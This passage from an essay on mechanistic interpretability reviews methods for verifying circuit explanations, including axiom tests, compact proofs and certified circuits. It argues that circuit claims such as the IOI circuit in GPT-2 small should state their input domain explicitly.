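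Passing a check on every input doesn't make a claim an explanation, since a table of all 12,769 answers would also pass. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the earlier account left open how the MLP block computes its part, and that listing the block's output for every input wouldn't explain it.

### Checking the steps in between

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose testing each step of an account as well as its final answer. They write the account as a program with one step for each stage of the network. One function translates the network's activations into the program's terms, and another translates back. The account then has to satisfy four axioms:

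| Axiom | Test at each stage |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the network and the program up to this stage. Do their states match after translation? |
| Component equivalence | Start the program's step from the network's own previous state. Does the result match the network's next state? |
| Prefix replaceability | Run the program up to this stage, then let the network finish. Is the answer unchanged? |
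| Component replaceability | Replace only this stage with the program's step. Is the answer unchanged? |

Each test must succeed with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution. The prefix tests matter because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps fails on 5% of inputs, the whole program could fail on up to half of them.

Their main example is 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause has the form "x or y", and either variable may be negated. Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it reached 99.76% accuracy. The axioms specify the domain exactly, but more than 10¹⁸ formulas of this size are possible, so the evidence is still statistical. The team estimated ε from a sample and reported the upper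 end of a 95% confidence interval.

In their account, the first layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons each respond to some of the 32 possible assignments, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons fires. They described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists the assignments that make each neuron fire. The other uses decision trees, which allow some assignments to lower a neuron's activation.

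| Upper bound on failures | Lists of assignments | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Program's states differ from the neurons' states | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Answer changes when the program replaces the network up to this point | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simpler version describes the neurons less accurately but changes fewer answers. Anyone who tested only the outputs would have preferred it.

Palumbo and colleagues also retested the account of modular addition and got an ε of 0.000335. This is the 95% bound when about 8,900 inputs produce no mismatch, and 8,900 is roughly the number of pairs outside the training set. They could have replaced the bound with an exact figure by checking the remaining pairs. But they counted two intermediate states as equal whenever the states had the same downstream effects. When they rounded the states to one decimal place, ε for the second step was 1, the worst possible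 value. So a claim about intermediate steps depends on what counts as a match, even when every input can be checked.

### Compact proofs

Enumerating every input soon takes too much compute, but understanding the mechanism can reduce the work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP block. The domain is all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences, weighted equally. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

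The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

A compact proof uses facts like these to establish a lower bound on accuracy. The first part is a mathematical argument that, for any model with this architecture, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure above the true accuracy. The second part is the result of that calculation for a particular model. If the result is 0.95, the model is right on at least 95% of the sequences, with no sampling error. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

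| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The model's separate paths, and the fact that order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also how attention grows with the size of a number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force. Because a head's output is a weighted average, a model that is right on (10, 10, 50, 30), (20, 20, 50, 30) and the other simple sequences of this kind must also be right on (10, 20, 50, 30). The proof therefore has to consider only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

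The sub-cubic proofs go further by assuming the worst about whatever the account leaves out. This can be far too pessimistic. For instance, when two terms depend on the same number, a crude proof takes the worst value of each separately, even if no single number could produce both. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting one term into its average and the variation around it. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof established only 34.9% accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

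Proofs that used more of the mechanism were shorter, and among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for models that fitted the mechanistic account more closely. But the shortest proofs still had loose bounds. A bound of 70.2% guarantees at least that accuracy, but the model's actual accuracy may be higher. The main obstacle to tighter bounds is small errors with no known pattern. They may cancel in the real model, but a proof has to assume that they add up. One version that treated the leftover terms more crudely proved an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

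*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations found by other methods, because a good explanation should give a short proof and a tight bound. But the theorem is about the model's accuracy, so it would still hold if someone found a different, equally good explanation of the same weights. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition.

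### Certifying a circuit near chosen inputs

Pixel values can vary continuously, so nobody could enumerate even the slight variations of a single image. Neural-network verifiers avoid this by calculating what a network can output over a whole region of inputs at once. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits in small image models. They feed the same input to the model M and the circuit C, and check whether the outputs can ever differ by more than a tolerance δ:

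$$\forall z \in B_\epsilon(x_1) \cup \dots \cup B_\epsilon(x_k): \quad \lVert C(z;\alpha) - M(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

The ball B around an image x contains every input within distance ε of x, and α is a fixed set of replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. The claim therefore covers every input in the balls around the k chosen images, but for only one choice of ablation. A second guarantee holds the images fixed and covers every replacement activation that the rest of the network could produce on a region of inputs.

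To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole model and remove components one at a time, as long as the verifier can still certify the result. On 100 batches of images per dataset, they compared this with the same search using only sampled inputs. In the table, a circuit is robust if it stays within tolerance over the whole region.

| Dataset | Robust circuits, sampled search | Robust circuits, certified search | Average size, sampled and certified | Average time, sampled and certified |
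|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 s and 50 min |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 s and 10 min |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 s and 17 min |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 3 min |

The 100% is true by construction. It is more surprising that certification needed only about one to three extra components. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation met the guarantee about replacement activations.

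Adding components doesn't always make a circuit more faithful. In one of Hadad and colleagues' toy networks, a single component reproduces the output, adding a second breaks the match, and adding a third restores it. They prove that this can't happen under three conditions: the circuit must meet both guarantees, the region for replacement activations contains the region for inputs, and any mixture of possible activations also counts as possible. Under these conditions, their search ends with a circuit from which no set of components can be removed.

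### Certifying the search instead

*Certified Circuits* deals with a different source of doubt, the tendency of a search to return another circuit after small changes to the dataset.

| | Hadad and colleagues | *Certified Circuits* |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | Inputs near the chosen examples, or replacement activations | Up to r examples in the discovery dataset, by addition, removal or substitution |
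| What stays fixed | The model and the circuit | The model and the search method |
| What the guarantee covers | The circuit's output, to within δ | Whether each certified component belongs to the circuit |
| Strength | Proof | 99.9% confidence |
| Models tested | Small image models | GPT-2 small and standard image models |

The method reruns an ordinary circuit search on 1,000 random subsets of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p. A component is certified as in the circuit if the search selects it in more than a share τ of runs, with allowance for sampling error, and as out if the search rejects it equally often. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out. The number of changes covered is

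$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For images, the default settings are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The fraction is then log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, which rounds down to r = 1. In other words, a researcher could replace any one image with anything at all. The new image would be deleted in 60% of runs and could affect only the other 40%. A component selected in more than 95% of runs would therefore still be selected in more than 55%. (The paper's theorem states that the decision stays the same. This argument shows only that it can't flip from "in" to "out", since 55% is below the threshold and the method might now abstain.)

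The largest radius in the paper is 59. Reaching it with τ = 0.95 would require deleting about 99% of the examples in every run, which is practical only for a large dataset. Even a radius of 59 wouldn't cover a move from IOI templates to web text, because that move replaces every prompt.

A stable circuit can also be the wrong explanation of the behaviour. In the original IOI prompts, the repeated name is always the giver's, so the method could certify a component that tracks the giver when the researcher wanted one that tracks repetition. *Certified Circuits* says its circuits "provably reflect the concept", but it proves only that they are stable. Elsewhere the paper limits the guarantee to a particular dataset and set of changes.

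### Can a region contain a meaning?

An image normally still shows the same thing if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Words can't be changed slightly in this way, because most points near the embedding of "drink" correspond to no word, and a synonym such as "beverage" may be some distance away.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) builds regions from synonyms. For each word in a sentence, it takes the embeddings of the word's synonyms and includes all the points between them. The resulting region covers every combination of synonyms, along with many points that no sentence could produce. But swapping synonyms only roughly preserves meaning, since two words can be interchangeable in one sentence and not in another.

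Their guarantees apply to the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that researchers use to read features, and not to circuits. For an autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would remain among the strongest throughout such a region, even after they retrained the autoencoder for this purpose. They think the model is partly responsible, because its predicted next token changed on 21% of sentences when they replaced a single word with a synonym. If a model processes synonymous sentences differently, a faithful account of it has to reflect that difference. Current verifiers also can't follow a region through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff constructed a new region at each layer.

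"Sentences with an indirect object" is harder still to turn into a region, because people disagree about whether sentences like "John baked a cake for Mary" belong. Some grammarians reserve the term "indirect object" for sentences like "John gave Mary a drink", which would exclude all the IOI templates. A claim about every member of a class can't be proved without a rule for membership.

### Using a generator as the domain

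A generator or grammar can define the class of inputs. The 15 IOI templates, with their lists of names, places and objects, already do this. A richer grammar could add passives, repeated names and a third character. The claim would then be about the sentences the grammar generates.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proves a circuit claim over a stated domain and writes that "the domain is part of the claim". He studied how a model the size of GPT-2 small chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. A solver, a program that either proves a logical statement or finds a counterexample, confirmed that a circuit with three edges made the same choice as a simple reference program on every prompt. Running the prompts would have shown that too, but the solver also proved that the choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01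 in each coordinate of the final residual stream.

But this circuit came from a modified model. Somani removed the model's normalization layers, replaced an attention head with a short symbolic program and retrained that program's connections to the rest of the model. The small circuits he had tried to extract earlier were nearly exact, but not exact beyond the data used to find them. On a similar task with brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads. The proof therefore shows what the modified model does, and he doesn't claim that the original model works the same way.

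The IOI circuit cannot have a guarantee without exceptions even on the original templates, because the circuit and GPT-2 small sometimes predict different names. Checking all of the roughly 119 million template sentences would still give an exact failure rate under mean ablation. Pairing each sentence with every possible source of replacement activations from a set of the same size would take about 10¹⁶ comparisons.

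Richer grammars quickly make enumeration impossible. Adding five filler sentences, each chosen from a list of 100, would multiply the number of prompts by ten billion. Researchers would then need something like a compact proof for a model with many layers and MLP blocks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that the methods of Gross and colleagues and of Hadad and colleagues still work only on small models.

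Researchers can use a grammar to check whether a guarantee covers a new sentence. If the grammar can't generate "Mary, who was thirsty, got a drink from John", the guarantee doesn't apply to that sentence. To estimate how much of ordinary English the grammar leaves out, researchers would have to sample real text.

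## How to state the input domain of a claim

Researchers can publish an experimental circuit claim without defining its input domain, whereas a proof requires an exact domain from the start. The domain is easy to omit because circuit claims are usually worded as generics, such as "These heads implement indirect object identification." As Wilson notes in *Constraints on generality* (2020), generics don't state the conditions under which they are true, so readers have to look for those elsewhere in the paper.

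### What papers disclose now

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked how often papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal claim. For example, activation patching supports a claim about one pathway only if the patch doesn't activate another pathway that is normally dormant. Economists routinely state such assumptions when they make causal claims.

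One coder first assessed ten well-known papers, including the IOI study, and searched their main text:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions in a dedicated section? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it test whether they are false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it treat a score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without stating separate assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

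Two people then independently coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section. This adds little to the first result, because they read only abstracts and details such as the title and venue, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. By their count, 19 papers treated a score as causal support if disagreements were settled by a strict rule, and 26 if they were settled by a permissive one. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu warn that these counts depend on the coding rules, and that the results don't estimate how common the problem is because they chose the papers deliberately.

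They propose that authors of causal claims do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or state what finding would count against it.
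5. Discuss what remains of the conclusions if the assumptions fail.

This norm covers causal assumptions in general, not just the input domain. Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching, which are that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and that the metric captures the behaviour. None of these mentions inputs, so a paper on IOI could state all three and still leave open whether its claim is about 15 templates or about English in general.

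The audit's descriptions of individual papers also need checking. Lin and Liu write that the IOI study patched ten attention heads, but its circuit alone has 26. They also fault the study for not addressing parallel pathways, although Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over after an ablation and measured the effect of these heads.

Other proposals overlap with this one. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims of finding a minimal circuit. The checks include robustness on held-out data and stability across random seeds. A toy explanation of IOI passed most of them but failed two stability checks. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a model of fly vision, asks authors to name the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained solution for which a claim is true. Neither list is enough to specify the input domain. Under the checklist,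 for instance, prompts that put new names in the old templates would count as held-out data.

### How the extraction rule changed the conclusion

Sheng and Fu (2026) show in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* why a claim also has to specify how researchers obtained the circuit. They trained transformers on artificial proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The model receives premises and a goal and has to produce the next command. For example, the premises might be proofs of p and of q, and the goal "p and q". Names and irrelevant premises vary at random, but the rules of proof stay fixed.

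One question was whether an ordinary model and a sparse one, with 75% of its weights held at zero, share a circuit. Each has 1,024 attention heads. The table gives the overlap between their circuits for cases that both models solved.

| What Sheng and Fu compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The ten top heads, with ties broken by head number | 0.666 |
| The ten top heads, with ties broken at random | 0.028 |
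| The ten top groups of connections | 0.163 |
| Random groups of connections, weighted by score | 0.155 |

Two lists of ten heads have an overlap of 0.666 when they share eight heads. At 0.028, they share about one head in every two comparisons. Many heads had the same score, and the first rule ordered tied heads by number in both lists, so most of the apparent agreement came from the numbering. Someone who used that rule without reporting it could have concluded that the two models share a circuit.

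The extraction method changed another conclusion. Sheng and Fu compared models trained on single-rule proofs, multi-rule proofs or both before a final stage of reinforcement learning. When they searched for a compact circuit, models trained on both had the smallest circuits. When they pruned components up to a fixed loss, models trained only on multi-rule proofs had the smallest. Sheng and Fu warn against comparing sizes between the two methods, because the methods count different components. Even so, the claim that training on both gives the smallest circuits holds under only one of the methods. The ranking was more stable within each method. It stayed the same after repeating the compact search and after representing attention differently in the pruning search, though a looser loss limit changed which models had the largest circuits.

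Sheng and Fu also tested the models on other inputs. Models that solved 95.8% of proofs from the original generator solved only 2.9% when the goal came before the premises, and 0.4% when the proofs combined more steps. A circuit found on the original proofs therefore has almost no correct behaviour to explain on the others, and Sheng and Fu restrict their findings to proofs from the original generator.

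They recommend that authors report the kind of circuit they extracted, the extraction rule and its threshold, how they scored components and broke ties, the random baseline, how they represented attention, the level at which they compared circuits, and any tests that limit the interpretation. Of these items, only the tests concern inputs.

### Other inputs and other models

A finding can generalize to other inputs or to other models, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, deals with models. Head 9.6 of GPT-2 small has no counterpart at the same position in another model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott therefore proposes five ways in which components of two models could correspond:

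| Axis | What the components have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same thing |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are in similar layers |
| Relational | They interact with other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | They correspond to similar regions of, for example, the space of weights |

Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine random seeds of each. In all four sizes, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but the layers they appeared in varied. So "these heads form early in training" generalized across the models better than "these heads are in layer 3". Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

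A domain statement needs separate entries for models and inputs. Trott's framework mentions prompts only in a footnote, as a possible further source of variation. But if every test used the original templates, finding name movers in ten more models would provide no evidence about passive sentences. An account of GPT-2 small that was true of every English sentence could also be false of Pythia. For example, IOI circuits divide clearly by name order in GPT-2 small, but this division is absent in Gemma-2 2B.

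### Constraints on generality in psychology

Psychologists have had a similar problem, since they test samples of people, situations and stimuli but want to draw conclusions about much larger populations. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, observe that few papers identify their target population, which leaves readers to assume the broadest one. They propose that every empirical paper include a statement that identifies and justifies its target populations.

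FORRT's glossary entry *Constraints on Generality (COG)* adds that, by default, readers may assume a condition doesn't matter to whether the effect replicates if authors don't list it. This gives authors a reason to be specific. If a claim about the IOI circuit didn't mention objects, it would imply that the circuit works as well for a kiss as for a drink, and failures on kisses would count against the claim. The default is reasonable for things that vary within a generator but too strong for ordinary text, which varies in far more ways than anyone could list. For ordinary text, authors should distinguish conditions they have tested from conditions they haven't.

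The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) has taken up the idea. In its *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, SPSP asks authors to describe the population to which they expect a finding to apply, and to explain why they expect it to vary or not. This is evidence that SPSP found the proposal workable, but not that most psychologists write such statements or that writing them has made psychologists' conclusions more accurate.

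### What a domain statement needs

For a circuit claim, a complete statement would have ten entries:

1. **Model and checkpoint.** The exact weights, together with the circuit and the method that found it.
2. **Behaviour.** What the model does, and whether the claim is about which components matter, the algorithm, or the output of the isolated circuit.
3. **Generator or corpus.** The templates or sampling rule for both discovery and evaluation, including how often each kind of input occurs.
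4. **Exclusions.** Inputs that the authors left out, such as prompts that the model got wrong, and whether they decided this before seeing the results.
5. **Reference distribution.** The source of the replacement activations.
6. **Metric and tolerance.** How the authors measured the match, and how large a mismatch they accept.
7. **Average and worst case.** Both results, with the number of inputs behind them.
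8. **Variations tested.** Every change to the inputs that the authors tried, including those that made no difference.
9. **Intended domain.** The inputs about which the authors want to draw conclusions, and their reason for extending the claim that far.
10. **Known failures.** Inputs on which the claim is false.

The sixth entry needs more detail than papers often give. For example, it has to specify whether the test was edge-level or source-level, since Bayat Makou and colleagues got very different scores from the two. It also needs something to compare the score with, such as the scores of random circuits of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* criticizes the IOI circuit's reported faithfulness for lacking such a comparison.

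The list of variations matters because an experiment can't distinguish explanations that agree on all the inputs it uses. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal which is which, but a magnet will. For IOI, sentences in which the repeated name isn't the giver's could distinguish such explanations.

Researchers can justify extending a claim to a wider domain by sampling inputs at random from that domain, or by giving evidence that the mechanism and its support factors are present there. If they have done neither, they can still describe the wider claim as a conjecture.

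### A statement for the IOI circuit

The usual claim is that "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by suppressing the repeated name." The table states the domain of a narrower claim, that the 26 heads on their own choose the same name as the full model. The results come from several studies with somewhat different tests, so they are less comparable than results from a single experiment.

| Entry | IOI circuit |
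|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | GPT-2 small, released weights. The circuit has 26 attention heads, which Wang and colleagues found by manual patching. All MLP blocks keep running. |
| Behaviour | Giving the indirect object a higher logit than the subject. The model does this on 99.3% of prompts. |
| Generator | 15 templates in two name orders, with fillers chosen at random from lists of names, places and objects. Discovery and evaluation used the same templates. |
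| Exclusions | Names, places and objects longer than one token. The templates never include a third person or repeat the indirect object's name. |
| Reference distribution | The average over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names |
| Metric and tolerance | Whether the circuit and the model prefer the same name. The original study set no tolerance. |
| Average | Same name on about 98.8% of 100,000 prompts. The circuit's average logit difference is 87% of the model's. |
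| Worst case | With replacement activations from single sentences, a KL divergence of 8.83, compared with an average of 0.59. The circuit chose the wrong name in all ten of the worst cases. |
| Variations tested | With two mentions of each name, the circuit's logit difference is 1.3 times the model's. With a third mention of the indirect object, it is 2.6 times the model's. |
| Intended domain | The 15 templates. The same heads also have the largest effects when both names repeat, which is a reason to extend the claim about which heads matter, but not the claim about output. |
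| Known failures | The circuit reproduces only 15% of the model's errors. Its worst cases often involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. |

An abstract could include a shorter version of this table: "On 15 templates in which only the giver's name repeats, 26 attention heads predict the same name as the full GPT-2 small model on about 98.8% of prompts when the other heads are fixed at their average over three-name sentences. The 26 heads do not reproduce most of the model's errors."

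The short version omits the algorithm, which would need its own statement. The known failures in that statement would include prompts where both names repeat and prompts where the object seems to have changed the answer.

### Cost and false precision

The first six entries require no new experiments, since anyone who has run the test already knows its model, prompts and metric. The later entries can require testing more prompts, which takes little compute for GPT-2 small but a lot for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Designing the variations also takes work.

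The number of prompts needed to test a claim also depends on the tolerance. According to *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), this number grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true value and the threshold. Suppose researchers want to show that a circuit keeps at least 85% of the model's logit difference. If the true figure is 86% instead of 87%, they need about four times as many prompts, other things being equal. Researchers can use fewer prompts by choosing a looser tolerance, as long as it is still strict enough for the claim's intended use. They can also write "not tested" in an entry, which is more useful to readers than leaving it blank.

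A figure such as 98.8% looks more exact than it is, because it depends heavily on the choice of ablation. With 100,000 prompts, the sampling error is less than 0.1 percentage points, but agreement falls to about 90.8% if the replacement activations come from one three-name sentence instead of an average. Reporting the range across several reasonable ablations would be more honest than adding decimal places. Any single tolerance is also somewhat arbitrary, so authors should publish the score for every prompt and let readers apply their own tolerance.

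### Boilerplate

Required statements can become boilerplate. Authors could paste "our results may not generalize beyond the inputs tested" into every paper, and it would always be true. Lin and Liu expect this problem with their own norm and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory checklists.

A reviewer could ask whether the statement would help someone choose the next experiment. "We expect the circuit to fail when both names repeat" would help, unlike pasted boilerplate, because it specifies a kind of sentence and an expected result. An entry for a generator or a worst case is also harder to fill with boilerplate than an open-ended limitations section.

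### Shrinking a claim until it can't fail

Authors could also protect a claim by narrowing its domain after every failure. If they kept doing this, the claim would eventually cover only the prompts they had already tested, so no new prompt could contradict it. It would then fall outside the field as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, because they require explanations to be falsifiable.

Researchers could be tempted to exclude the romantic objects (the kiss, the necklace and the ring) from the IOI circuit's domain, because doing so would remove most of its listed worst cases. It would also remove three-eighths of the prompts, if the dataset's eight objects are equally common. Yet a claim about "sentences with non-romantic objects" might sound only slightly narrower than the original. Authors who narrow a domain should therefore report what share of the original inputs they removed, and keep the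 original result in the paper.

Narrowing the domain can still be legitimate if it leads to a new prediction. If romantic objects cause the failures, the circuit should also do badly on new prompts that mention a rose or a love letter. If it does well on those, the exclusion only removed inconvenient cases. People must also be able to check the boundary without running the circuit, because otherwise "romantic" could come to mean any object on which the circuit fails.

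Stating the domain before the evaluation makes it visible when a claim is later narrowed to exclude a failure. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) makes the same case for psychology, where people can argue indefinitely after a failed replication about whether the procedure was close enough to the original. If Wang and colleagues had stated in advance that their account covered any English sentence with a giver and a recipient, the DoubleIO prompts would have tested it directly, and it would have failed. If they had limited it to sentences in which one name repeats, the same prompts would have tested whether it extends beyond its stated domain.
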